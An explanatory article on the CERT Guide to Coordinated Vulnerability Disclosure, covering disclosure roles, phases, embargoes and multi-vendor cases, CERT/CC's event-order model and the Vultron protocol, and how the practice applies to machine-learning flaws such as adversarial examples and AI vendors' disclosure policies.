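# The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure and Its Application to AI

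## The 2017 guide: who takes part in a disclosure and what each does

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means telling the people who can fix a security flaw about it before telling the public. Usually, someone finds a flaw in software and reports it to the company that makes it. The company prepares a fix, and then both publish information about the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has helped with cases like this since 1988. It is part of the Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and much of its work is putting people who know about flaws in touch with people who can act on them.

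In August 2017 four CERT/CC staff, Allen Householder, Garret Wassermann, Art Manion and Chris King, published a long guide to the practice, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. They drew one general lesson from nearly three decades of casework, that many of the questions people fight over in disclosure have no single right answer. They wrote it partly because companies that had never thought of themselves as software makers were connecting cars, medical devices and household goods to the internet, and were getting their first vulnerability reports from strangers. CERT/CC's staff kept having the same conversation with each newcomer, and compared the newcomers' reactions to the stages of grief. The stakes had also risen. In 2004 CERT/CC caused a controversy by advising people to switch browsers because of a flaw in the most popular one, and the guide asks readers to imagine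 the same advice about a car or a bank.

CERT/CC's role has changed since the 2017 guide. From 2020 it hosted VINCE, an online platform where reporters and vendors work on cases together, with sponsorship from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 17 September 2026 CISA opened a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*).

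### What counts as a vulnerability

Householder and colleagues define a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone break a security policy, even an unstated one. The cause can be a programming mistake, a poor design decision, a careless setting, an unexpected interaction between systems, or a change in the surrounding environment. Their example of environmental change is the Flatiron Building in New York, which was built before the Wright brothers flew, so its designers could hardly have planned for an attacker hitting it with an airliner.

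The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure also offers a plainer working description of a vulnerability as an undesirable, exploitable and probably unintended feature of software or hardware that gives an attacker abilities they would otherwise lack. This description is narrower because it requires an attacker and a component to exploit. The difference matters for AI because a system can do things its makers never wanted even when all its code works as written.

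A recent case illustrates the wide definition. On 16 November 2026 CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#604762, a public advisory. According to the note, *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), Apple's file system can treat two spellings of a file name, one with "ß" and one with "ss", as the same file. Several archive tools and packaging systems compare the names byte by byte and treat them as different. A local attacker can use the second spelling to get past a program's checks and overwrite a file those checks are meant to protect. The flaw is the mismatch between the file system and the tools, and it would be hard to find by inspecting either alone.

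Several of the affected vendors assigned CVE IDs to their part of the problem. A CVE ID is a public identifier for one vulnerability under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. Two reports of similar flaws may reach a vendor by different routes, and a shared ID lets everyone check that they are discussing the same vulnerability.

The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure defines CVD as gathering information from people who find vulnerabilities, sharing it among those with a stake in them, and telling the public about the flaws and their remedies. Throughout the process, everyone who knows about a flaw keeps asking what to do about it and who else needs to know. The case ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else to tell. The guide avoids the older term "responsible disclosure" because the parties never agreed on what it meant. Vendors thought it was irresponsible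 to publish a flaw without a patch, while finders thought vendors were irresponsible for taking so long to produce one.

### The five roles

The **finder** identifies the flaw. Almost anyone can be a finder. One of the guide's examples is a five-year-old in San Diego who got into his father's Xbox Live account by holding down the space bar. People who look for flaws on purpose have various motives, including curiosity, money, reputation, politics and a wish to make people safer. They mostly want vendors to respond. In a survey by a working group under the US Commerce Department, which the guide cites, 70% of researchers expected regular communication about their report, while only 15% expected a bounty. Sixty per cent named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. The survey also found that 92% took part in some form of CVD, but that figure is probably too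 high for researchers as a whole, since those who answer questions about disclosure are likely to be the ones who already do it.

The **reporter**, usually the finder, is the person who tells a vendor or a coordinator about a vulnerability. Sometimes the two are different people. For example, a criminal may find an unreported flaw and exploit it in malware, and an analyst who takes the malware apart may then report the flaw. The reporter should give the vendor the exact version affected, the steps or demonstration code needed to reproduce the problem, the likely harm, and any date by which the reporter means to publish.

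The **vendor** makes or maintains the product and has to fix it. It can be a multinational or a student who puts a free app in a store. The vendor knows the code better than anyone but often learns of the flaw from an outsider, and it wants time to fix the flaw and no bad press. In return for that time, it owes the reporter an acknowledgement and regular updates. Householder and colleagues tell customers not to judge a vendor by how few public vulnerabilities its products have, because a short list may only mean that the vendor threatens people who report flaws or that nobody has looked for them.

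The **deployer** runs the product and may be a hospital's IT department or a person with a laptop. Deployers tend to hear about a flaw last, even though their systems are at risk. They want a clear description and a patch that breaks nothing, and they have to fit installing it around their other work. The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure distinguishes a product from an instance of it. CVD repairs the product, while finding and patching each running copy is part of vulnerability management, which mostly begins where CVD stops.

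The **coordinator** passes information between the others and helps them agree. National incident response teams do this, as do commercial bug bounty firms and CERT/CC itself. Since a coordinator has limited staff and must choose among cases, it owes the reporter a clear statement of how much it will take on. Householder and colleagues suggest calling one in when:

- the reporter is new to the process, or has no time to see a case through;
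- many vendors need to act;
- the reporter and the vendor disagree, for example about whether the flaw is real, how bad it is or when to publish;
- the flaw threatens infrastructure such as internet routing, so that major deployers may need to hear about it as well as vendors.

One party can hold several roles. A cloud company is both vendor and deployer of its own service, so it can sometimes patch every system within minutes of changing the code. CERT/CC has played all five roles at one time or another.

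### One flaw from discovery to deployment

Householder and colleagues divide a case into six phases. To illustrate them, suppose a company of thirty people sells appointment-booking software that several hundred clinics run on their own servers.

**Discovery.** An administrator at one clinic notices that she can open a different patient's booking by changing a number in the web address. Before going further, she installs a second copy of the program, fills it with made-up patients and tries again there. This follows the guide's advice to test on equipment one has permission to use and away from real data. In health care, looking at real records can also break privacy law.

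**Reporting.** The company's website has no address for security reports, only a general contact form that requires a customer number. The administrator has one, but an outside researcher would not, and CERT/CC's own staff have had the same problem when trying to reach vendors. The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure recommends a dedicated, well-publicised email address and another channel for people who cannot or will not use it. The administrator sends the version number, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a description of what an attacker could read, and mentions that she would like to give a talk about it in the autumn.

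**Validation and triage.** A report is unverified until someone reproduces the problem. A developer at the company repeats the steps, sees the stranger's booking and replies within two days. The company then has to decide which other work to postpone. Scoring systems rank vulnerabilities by severity, but Householder and colleagues warn against hard cut-offs, such as ignoring everything that scores below 7 out of 10, because no scoring system is that precise. Here the flaw exposes medical appointments, so the company fixes it before working on the next feature. The two sides agree to publish in sixty days. In 2017, Householder and colleagues put the normal range at 45 to 90 days and advised treating any such figure as a starting point for negotiation.

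**Remediation.** The report described one way to reach the faulty code. The developers look for others and find that the invoices page lacks the same check. They fix both, and the administrator confirms that the patch works on her spare copy. Had the fix taken much longer, the company could have told clinics to switch off online bookings temporarily, which the guide would count as a stopgap. The guide favors a well-tested patch that arrives late over a hasty one that causes new problems.

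**Public awareness.** Each side drafts an advisory and shows it to the other, so that neither is surprised by the other's and the administrator gets credit. The company requests a CVE ID and puts it in both drafts. On the agreed date it releases the patch and both publish. The company could instead have included the patch in a routine update without mentioning the flaw, which Householder and colleagues call a silent fix. They argue against it because installing patches takes effort, and deployers put it off unless they know why it matters. The later web edition of CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adds that, in an ideal case, the public CVE record appears next, and then the US National Vulnerability Database adds its own entry with a severity score.

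**Deployment.** Some clinics install the patch that evening, others wait for a scheduled maintenance window, and a few never open the email. A month later, the company sees from its download log that a third of its customers have not updated, so its staff start calling them. Householder and colleagues write that if nobody installs the fix, all the earlier work was futile.

Real cases may take these steps out of order or repeat them. The later web edition also separates validation from prioritisation, and assigns part of prioritisation to deployers because they too must decide what to patch first. The booking case is easy because it has one vendor, a patient reporter and no rival finder. More vendors, or a longer embargo (an agreement to keep the flaw private until a set date or event), would make it much harder.

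### Principles, and the limits of a guide

Householder and colleagues list seven principles behind the procedure, although the last is closer to a description of the problem. They take the first, reducing harm, from public health. A doctor treating drug users does not wait for a drug-free society, and similarly a security team should not wait for flawless software. The team can reduce harm by shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and the repair of the last system that has it.

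Presuming benevolence means treating anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw as probably sincere, even if the person also wants money or fame and is tiresome to deal with. The guide treats this as a working assumption, to be dropped when evidence points the other way. The recipient still has to check what the report claims. The assumption is practical because a vendor that distrusts its reporters starts to sound distrustful, and reporters who feel insulted may publish without warning.

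Avoiding surprise works in a similar way, because people who learn from the news about a flaw they thought they were handling in private are less likely to cooperate next time. Exchanging drafts, as the two sides did in the booking case, helps prevent this, as does publishing a disclosure policy. The CERT Guide also favors rewarding good conduct with credit, gifts or money over punishing bad conduct. It advises learning from each case to improve the process and avoid writing the same kind of flaw again. It notes that CVD has no generally accepted code of ethics and borrows from computing societies and from journalism, where reporters also weigh the public's need for information against the harm of publishing it.

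The seventh heading is that disclosure is a "wicked problem". The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced the term in 1973 for problems that have no definitive formulation, no clear point at which they are solved, and only better or worse answers. Householder and colleagues list ten features of such problems and assert that disclosure has them, offering the guide itself as evidence. That argument is thin, and not all ten features fit equally well. Wicked problems are supposed to be essentially unique and to give no chance to learn by trial and error, which is hard to reconcile with a principle of learning from each case. Other features fit much better. Nobody can take back a publication or observe the attacks that would have happened on a different date, so even afterwards the parties may not agree on whether they chose well. Their interests also differ. Manion told CyberScoop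 when the guide came out that "a bit of game theory creeps in" and that the best result overall may not be the best for each party.

This is also why the CERT guide insists that it is not a standard. It offers CERT/CC's experience of what tends to work, claims no authority to say how anyone ought to handle a case, and refers readers who want formal rules to two international standards, ISO/IEC 29147 on disclosure and ISO/IEC 30111 on how vendors handle reports. The guide's six phases are an expanded version of ISO/IEC 30111. Apart from the occasional survey figure, the support for its advice is casework, so readers have to trust the experience of people who have handled many cases for much of it.

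In 2019 Householder and colleagues at CERT/CC republished the whole report as a wiki and began revising it in response to readers' comments. A later edition, on GitHub, adds passages on machine learning and turns much of the troubleshooting advice into "recipe cards". Each card lists a problem, the roles it affects and the phases where it usually arises. The current official US guidance for companies setting up a disclosure programme is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). In it, CISA and its partners, including the National Security Agency, tell suppliers to publish a disclosure policy, promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith, and assign CVE IDs to the flaws in their products.

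## Embargoes and cases with many vendors, 2017 to 2022

The sixty-day agreement in the clinic example was an embargo. An embargo gives the vendor time to write and test a fix before attackers learn where to look. But in the meantime, the clinics run software they don't know is faulty, and anyone who has already found the flaw can keep using it. In *Designing Vultron*, Householder (2022) distinguishes embargoes from non-disclosure agreements. The parties to an embargo sign no contract, and any of them may leave without legal penalty. They have a reason to keep their word because they will probably have to deal with each other again.

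### How long to wait

CERT/CC's default embargo is 45 days, after which it publishes whether or not the vendor has a patch. CERT/CC (2000) announced the rule on a security mailing list, effective 9 October 2000, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still set the same limit in June 2026. The policy counts the 45 days from the initial report, but CERT/CC's advice to vendors counts them from its first attempt to contact the vendor. If CERT/CC needs a week to find the right address, the vendor gets 38 days under the policy and 45 under the advice.

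CERT/CC doubts that a deadline shorter than 45 days would help, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. It also argues that without a deadline, people who find flaws often feel they have to publish them to force the vendor to act. This supports having a deadline, but doesn't show that 45 days is better than 60. In practice CERT/CC negotiates. It publishes sooner if attacks have begun, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Until November 2026, some finders gave vendors 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) and Google Project Zero's *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) then replaced that period because AI had sped up bug-finding.

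Researchers like to present new attacks at the big security conferences in August, and Householder and colleagues say that CERT/CC receives more reports in the months before. They accept delaying publication when a vendor is making honest progress, when the flaw threatens safety or infrastructure, or when someone discovers late that other products depend on the faulty code. They suggest that people might withhold a life-threatening flaw indefinitely, until few vulnerable systems remain, as long as there is no sign that attackers know about it. Five years later, Householder ruled out indefinite embargoes. His rules require every embargo to have a definite end date, usually a few days to a few months away, and the parties may not keep extending it to avoid publication.

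### When an embargo fails

Embargoes often end early, for example when someone copies the wrong person into an email or posts that they have just found something in a particular product. Householder and colleagues advise finding out what leaked and how, then deciding whether to publish earlier than planned. They also advise against dropping even vague hints ("Don't tease"), because a skilled person who knows that a feature has a flaw can often find it.

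Another person may also find the same flaw independently. Householder and colleagues describe documented cases as relatively rare in one chapter, but in the next they quote a finding that rediscovery is "not particularly uncommon". The studies they cite partly explain the inconsistency, because their estimates differ. One study estimated that after a year, others had found and disclosed 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a secret stockpile. Another put the annual rediscovery rate at 11% to 20% for browsers and 22% for Android. If rediscovery happens at a steady rate, even 22% a year means only about a 3% chance within 45 days. So in 2017, rediscovery during a 45-day embargo by someone who would report the flaw was fairly unlikely. These figures don't include attackers who keep their discoveries secret.

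A second report of the same flaw may mean that the flaw is easy to find, which is a reason to publish quickly. But it may also mean very little, because researchers talk to each other, look in the same places, and sometimes share a finding before reporting it so that several of them can claim a bounty. Householder and colleagues therefore prefer to decide case by case how quickly to publish. Their cautionary example is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library used by much of the web. Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it at about the same time. When the second report came in, the OpenSSL team suspected a leak and published quickly, before some of the people who needed to act were ready.

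The case for publishing is much clearer once attackers are using a flaw. Secrecy then mainly keeps information from defenders, so Householder and colleagues recommend publishing what is known as soon as possible, even without a patch. Ideally the notice includes a stopgap for deployers.

A vendor may also stop answering. Householder and colleagues suggest first assuming that its staff are busy or have moved on, and trying again. If that fails, the reporter should warn the vendor before publishing and can attach a draft. If nobody can reach the vendor, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests bringing in a coordinator or publishing alone. It adds that such vendors often become easier to reach after a public disclosure or two. Ignoring reports can have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the hardware maker ASUS included the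 company's lack of an adequate process for handling reports.

### Why more vendors make it harder

Most software contains parts that other people wrote. If a shared library has a flaw, its developer has to fix it first, and then every company that uses the library has to add the fix to its own product. Householder and colleagues call this a vertical supply chain. Android was a severe case for years. A fix could pass from the library's developer to Google, then to the phone maker, then to the network carrier, and finally to the phone. Each extra step made the owner less likely to get the fix promptly, or at all.

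In a horizontal supply chain, many vendors have made the same mistake in their own code, often because they followed the same flawed specification or copied the same bad example. No single fix can be passed along to all of them. In 2002, researchers found flaws in many vendors' implementations of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. In 2017, CERT/CC still considered this the most complex case it had ever coordinated.

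The guide's largest count is of Android apps. In 2014 CERT/CC used automated tests to find more than 23,000 apps that failed to check properly whether they were connected to the right server, a mistake that lets someone on the same network intercept the traffic. It coordinated with thousands of vendors, and spot checks suggested that many developers had made the same errors independently. Although the testing was automated, every affected developer still had to learn of the problem and fix it. Stock and colleagues, whom the guide cites, had a similar difficulty in 2016 when they tried to notify the operators of vulnerable websites in bulk, and their main obstacle was finding working contacts.

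Vendors also work at different speeds. Suppose vendor A has a fix ready and vendor B needs another month. If A waits, its own customers stay exposed. If A publishes, attackers can study its patch to learn how to attack B's customers. Householder and colleagues don't think this dilemma has a right answer, but they suggest persuading A to wait by pointing out that it will probably be the slow one in some later case, and that vendors that repeatedly publish early tend not to be told about the next flaw in advance. CERT/CC sometimes does withhold a report from a vendor it doesn't trust to cooperate, although that leaves the vendor's customers worse off through no fault of their own.

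An embargo is more likely to leak when more parties know about the vulnerability. If each party has a 1% chance of leaking, ten parties have about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and a hundred parties have about a 63% chance. This is a reason to tell as few people as possible, but the people left out can't prepare.

Communication also becomes harder with more parties, since ten who all write to each other separately have 45 conversations to keep up. CERT/CC traditionally relayed messages, using scripts that produced a separate encrypted email for each vendor. This let it control who knew what, but its staff became a bottleneck in busy cases. For some larger cases it used conference calls and shared mailing lists, which put the engineers in direct contact, though Householder and colleagues found that agreement could be harder to reach that way. From 2020, VINCE made a shared discussion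 a normal part of a case. This saves a lot of relaying but shows the participants more of what the others are doing.

### Meltdown and Spectre

All of these problems came up in 2017 with Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the way modern processors run instructions ahead of time in case they are needed. An attacker could use them to read data in memory that should have been off limits, such as another program's passwords. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and several academic researchers found them independently. Nobody could replace all the affected chips, so much of the repair had to happen in software. The group that knew about the flaws grew to include Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some of the developers of Linux.

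They planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work largely in public, and their visible work on the fix was enough to give the secret away. Outsiders noticed a big, hurried change to the way the system handles memory, with little explanation of why it was needed. On 2 January the technology site The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel's processors, and the companies published the next day.

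Many people had received no advance warning and had to start from scratch that week, including the developers of the OpenBSD operating system and many smaller cloud companies. Intel told US-CERT, the federal government's incident response team, only on 3 January. It later explained the timing to members of Congress by saying it had seen no sign of attacks. CERT/CC's policy sets a broader test, under which operators of critical infrastructure may be told early if their systems are at risk, even if nobody has attacked them yet. In its first public note on the flaws, CERT/CC advised people to replace their processors. Within days it changed the advice to installing updates.

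It's hard to say how much it would have helped to include more organizations in the embargo. More defenders would have been ready on 3 January, but the vulnerabilities might have become public sooner. A few months earlier, Householder and colleagues had described the problem as one of fairness, asking what would justify notifying one service provider and not another. They thought that in a complicated enough case a leak becomes almost certain and the parties "might as well go public".

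### Six events and seventy histories

In 2021 Householder and his co-author Jonathan Spring published *A State-Based Model for Multi-Party Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which offers a way to judge how well disclosure is going across many cases. They reduce each case to six events:

- **V**: the vendor learns of the flaw;
- **F**: a fix is ready;
- **D**: deployers have installed the fix;
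- **P**: the public learns of the flaw;
- **X**: someone publishes an exploit, meaning working attack code;
- **A**: someone observes attacks.

Six events can happen in 720 orders. However, a vendor can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and nobody can install a fix that doesn't exist, so V must come before F and F before D, which leaves 120 orders. The model also assumes that if the public learns of the flaw before the vendor does, the vendor finds out immediately afterwards, and that if an exploit appears before the public knows of the flaw, the public finds out immediately afterwards. These two assumptions reduce the total to 70, the number of histories in CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*.

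CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists twelve preferences for the order of events in a history. Each of V, F and D should come before each of P, X and A, which makes nine. The other three are that the public should know about the vulnerability before an exploit becomes public and before attacks begin, and that an exploit should become public before attacks begin. CERT/CC holds the last preference because it thinks attackers have a bigger advantage when they attack before the exploit is public. It isn't recommending that anyone publish exploits, which can help attackers.

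The clinic case could produce a good history: V, F, P, D, X, A. The company hears from the administrator, writes a patch and announces it, and the clinics install it. Later someone publishes an exploit, and attackers try it on systems that no longer have the flaw. This order satisfies all twelve preferences except "fix installed before the public knows", which is usually impossible unless the vendor runs the software itself, as a cloud company does.

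The worst history, A, X, P, V, F, D, satisfies none of the twelve. Criminals are already stealing patient records when someone posts their attack code online, which is how the public learns of the flaw. The company then hears about it from the public and can only start on a patch while the attacks continue.

To separate skill from luck, CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* calculates how often each order would occur if every event that could come next were equally likely. At the start of a case, V, P, X or A could come first, so each has a one in four chance. Multiplying the chances at each step gives the good history a probability of 1 in 384. The bad one has a probability of 1 in 12, because once the attacks and the exploit have happened, the model allows only one order for the rest. Luck alone would therefore produce the bad history 32 times as often as the good one.

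The same calculation gives a chance rate for each preference. A fix would be ready before the public knew in about 11% of cases, for instance. The skill score measures how much of the distance between chance and perfection the defenders have covered:

skill = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means success every time. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies this to 2,694 vulnerabilities that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. In 2,610 of them, or 96.9%, the fix was ready before the public knew. The formula gives a score of about 0.965. (CERT/CC prints 0.969 as the overall score, which is actually the raw success rate, but the difference is small.)

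Microsoft clearly did much better than the model's version of chance, but that baseline is easy to beat because the model has every flaw end in a published exploit and an attack. CERT/CC's *Benchmarking CVD* cites research suggesting that only about 5% of known vulnerabilities are both present in organisations and exploited. If the other 95% count as "fixed before attacks", the world as a whole scores 0.94 on that preference. Much of that score could come from attackers not trying to exploit the flaws. CERT/CC acknowledges that its data can't rule this out, yet it treats scores above 0.9 as reliable evidence of skill, which seems too generous for the preferences that involve attacks. CERT/CC suggests comparing teams with each other instead of with chance, once someone has collected the dates of all six events for enough cases.

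The model also records the order of events but not the time between them, so a patch released an hour before the first attack counts the same as one released a year before. Microsoft is also a large, experienced vendor, and when Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) applied the model to a more varied set of vulnerabilities, they found less skilful disclosure overall.

### Vultron: negotiating an embargo

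The six-event model describes what happens in a case, but not how the parties should agree on a date. Householder's Vultron is a proposed protocol that covers both that agreement and the rest of the case. He wrote it partly so that software could handle some of the routine messages between organisations.

A case is always in one of five embargo states. It starts with no embargo. When someone proposes a date, the embargo is *proposed*, and when the others accept, it is *active*. Anyone can then suggest a different date, which moves the embargo to *revise*, but the old date holds unless the others accept the new one. The embargo has *exited* when its date arrives or something ends it early. The parties should answer proposals explicitly and promptly, and a sender may treat a long silence as a refusal.

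The most useful rule for negotiating an embargo is to start with the shortest period anyone proposes. If a reporter offers 30 days and the vendor wants 90, they already agree on the first 30, so the vendor should accept those and immediately ask for more. If the reporter refuses, the vendor still has 30 days. If the vendor had rejected the offer, the reporter could have published the next morning or never sent the report. The rule also applies when the vendor wants the shorter period.

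Newcomers should accept the existing embargo before they see the report, but a vendor's own disclosure policy can conflict with it. If a vendor's policy is to publish within seven days and the embargo has three weeks left, Householder suggests that the others might wait two weeks before telling that vendor. This lowers the risk of early publication, but the vendor gets one week to write its fix instead of three.

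Householder grades the reasons for ending an embargo early:

- It must end at once when information about the flaw becomes public, including an exploit.
- It should end when there is evidence of attacks, or evidence that attackers have a working exploit.
- It may end when attackers seem to know the technical details, or when enough vendors have fixes ready, even if some do not.

He gives no formula for "enough", but suggests looking at the ready vendors' share of the market, who depends on whom for the fix, and the risk to public safety and infrastructure. The parties can't start a new embargo once the flaw or an exploit is public, or once attacks have begun. No one has to publish when an embargo ends. A vendor that needs another week can stay silent, but it can no longer expect the others to do the same.

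## Extending the guide to machine learning, 2020 to 2024

In 2020 CERT/CC's staff began asking whether their practice would work for machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules a programmer wrote. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) posed this question in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* as a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs. Spring and Householder wrote it with April Galyardt and Nathan VanHoudnos, from elsewhere in the Software Engineering Institute.

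They chose CVE IDs because security teams organise their work around them. The US National Vulnerability Database lists only flaws that have one, and when a federal rule requires agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed there. Commercial scanners identify the version of a program and look up its CVE IDs. So a flaw without an ID can be well known among researchers while the people running the affected systems never hear of it. Researchers had published more than 1,900 papers on attacks against machine learning since 2014, and Spring and colleagues saw no clear way for that research to reach operators.

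Some flaws in AI software can be handled like flaws in any other software. If TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, mishandles memory, its developers can patch it and the flaw can get a CVE ID. Flaws in the learning itself are harder to handle. Here, an algorithm is the mathematical procedure for training a model, and a trained model is the result, a versioned file that people can download and build into products. A flaw in an algorithm affects every model trained with it, much as a weakness in an encryption method affects every program that uses it. Other flaws affect only one trained model and its copies. As an example of a model flaw, Spring and colleagues used two popular image-recognition models that failed to detect a person wearing a T-shirt with a certain printed pattern.

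The example of an algorithm flaw was CERT/CC's own vulnerability note VU#425163, dated 19 March 2020, which concerns gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Gradient descent measures a model's errors on a set of examples and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce those errors. CERT/CC warned that anyone who can influence what such a model classifies can force it to give wrong answers, sometimes with very small changes to the input. Researchers had already done this to speech transcription, face recognition and, on a closed road, a Tesla's lane-keeping. The known attacks took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time.

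CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training models on manipulated examples, which makes attacks harder but does not prevent them all, and adding other safeguards around the model. It did not notify or list any vendors.

### One flaw in six steps

Spring and colleagues followed VU#425163 through six steps, which roughly match the phases in CERT/CC's guide.

Discovery would work almost the same way for machine learning, except that a large community of academics would become finders. Their findings would be hard to count. Two web browsers with the same kind of memory error get separate CVE IDs because each has its own fix. Models trained by gradient descent have no separate fixes for this flaw, so they would all share one ID. If IDs went to trained models instead, Spring and colleagues expected several hundred a year at most, compared with about 20,000 CVE IDs of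 all kinds in 2019. That looks too low, because they also write that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, which would mean that every new model needed at least one ID on release.

Report intake works for machine learning, but scoring a report's severity is difficult. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual measure, is based on a reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues reasoned that an attacker could exploit VU#425163 over a network, automatically, without an account or any help from the victim, and that fooling the model could crash the car it was steering, which gives the maximum score of 10.0. They doubted this result and suspected a fault in the scoring system. An algorithm has so many uses that it is hard to say what a reasonable worst case would be. The published note shows a score of 0 because CERT/CC left the fields blank. Research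 on such attacks didn't settle how worried people should be either. Much of it assumed an attacker who may make only tiny changes to an input, although an intruder who can alter a file at all can usually alter all of it.

The analysis step involves working out whether an organisation has the flaw, what causes it and how to limit the harm. An organisation can check which products and versions of ordinary software it has installed, but vendors rarely say which algorithm they used to train a model, and some may treat it as a trade secret. The cause of the flaw was also an open research question. CERT/CC's description of VU#425163 as a vulnerability in the algorithm is hard to reconcile with Spring and colleagues' admission that nobody knew which code to change or which algorithm to use instead. A workaround for one particular model is easier to find. A site worried about the T-shirt could switch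 to infrared cameras, because a pattern that fools them would have to give off heat and would be harder to make.

Coordination mostly failed because the flaw was already public, which left nothing to keep private, and because nobody had a list of products by training algorithm, so CERT/CC couldn't tell whom to contact. The SNMP flaws of 2002 also affected many vendors, but those vendors could at least repair their own code. Spring and colleagues feared that researchers would think a CVE ID reflected badly on their models and stop sharing them. They took some hope from the makers of medical devices, who had gradually learned to work with security teams, and from OpenAI, which had released its GPT-2 language model in stages over six months. The OpenAI comparison is loose because the company was delaying its own product, not reporting a flaw in someone else's.

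Machine learning researchers usually published attacks without warning anyone, while CERT/CC normally gives vendors 45 days before disclosing a flaw. Spring and colleagues thought these practices were almost certain to conflict and did not predict who would give way. For a flaw like VU#425163, though, an embargo would have achieved little, because vendors couldn't have used the time to write a fix.

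Operators usually respond to a vulnerability by finding the affected systems and patching them, but here scanners couldn't find the systems and there was no patch. Spring and colleagues considered that operators might learn exactly which of their systems were vulnerable and be unable to do anything about it. They thought it more likely that operators would realise they had taken on more risk than they knew, and would then drop some systems or protect them better. Dempsey and Grotto make a similar case in a Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, because they think too many organisations adopt AI without knowing its weaknesses. If no vendor can fix a flaw, there is good reason to tell deployers first. *Securing AI* (2022), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends that disclosures about machine learning concentrate more on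 informing users and less on informing vendors.

### Who owns an algorithm

VU#425163 seemed to qualify for an ID under the CVE programme's rules in 2020. CERT/CC, one of the organisations that may assign these IDs, had to treat an issue as a vulnerability if it violated a product's security policy. Spring and colleagues suggested that a classifier's acceptable error rate could count as such a policy. The rules also required a single shared ID when nobody can use a specification securely. MD5, a method of computing short fingerprints of files, was a precedent because it has a CVE ID for a weakness in the algorithm itself.

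The hash function MD5 has something like an owner, since the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published its specification. Gradient descent has no such body and exists in many variants. The basic version for neural networks dates from the late 1980s. Spring and colleagues wrote that the researchers who described it come closest to being its vendor, but that the term fits poorly if a vendor is supposed to maintain the product.

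For the same reason, no single vendor can issue the fix. If a carmaker learns that its sign-reading model is vulnerable, retraining it with gradient descent will produce another vulnerable model and leave other companies' models unchanged. The carmaker has no authority over how those companies train their models, and in 2020 it could not have given them a safe version of the method because none was known.

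Apple had an easier problem with CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, because it owned the models and could replace them. It fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Spring and colleagues note that this may already have been a CVE ID for a trained model, although Apple released too few details for them to be sure.

Several people at CERT/CC thought that VU#425163 belonged in a different catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, which lists general kinds of mistake instead of flaws in particular products. Besides the lack of an owner, they pointed out that some models never receive input from attackers, and that many organisations must promptly fix anything with a CVE ID, an obligation they couldn't have met for this flaw. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation, and wrote that they had not resolved the ownership question to their satisfaction. Treating the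 flaw as a general weakness seems the better choice, although operators don't organise their daily work around that catalogue as they do around CVE IDs.

Four years later, *Mind the Gap* (2024) still described getting the right organisation to take ownership of a vulnerability as one of the harder problems in AI security. It proposed that an independent third party oversee AI security incident reporting. AI products now receive CVE IDs. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, analysed entries from 2021 to 2025 and separated flaws in the AI supply chain from adversarial attacks on AI. Maugeri considered it unclear whether the CVE programme was ready to capture AI vulnerabilities adequately.

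### The web edition and a new response team

CERT/CC has since added AI to the web edition of its guide. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of difficulties with internet-connected devices, drawn from a study in 2014 and 2015. CERT/CC later decided that many of these difficulties also apply to AI.

One of these difficulties is opacity. An analyst can observe an AI system's inputs and outputs, but even the developers may not be able to interpret what happens in between. CERT/CC warns that opacity does not protect a system, because a determined attacker can work around it while the vendor struggles to test its own product. Developers also build other companies' models into their systems without being able to inspect them, as device makers do with ready-made drivers. They may then find it hard to update a system that depends on one version of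 such a model. The Android supply chain had a similar problem, although the library's developer could read the code.

CERT/CC also criticises the makers of AI systems and connected devices for naive threat models (assumptions about who might attack a system and how). It says that many of them drastically underestimate how hostile their products' environment will be, and that vendors new to security are often unprepared to receive reports from outsiders. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) supports this last point, finding that 44% of the vendors studied left AI out of their disclosure policies entirely and another 39% either dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive any.

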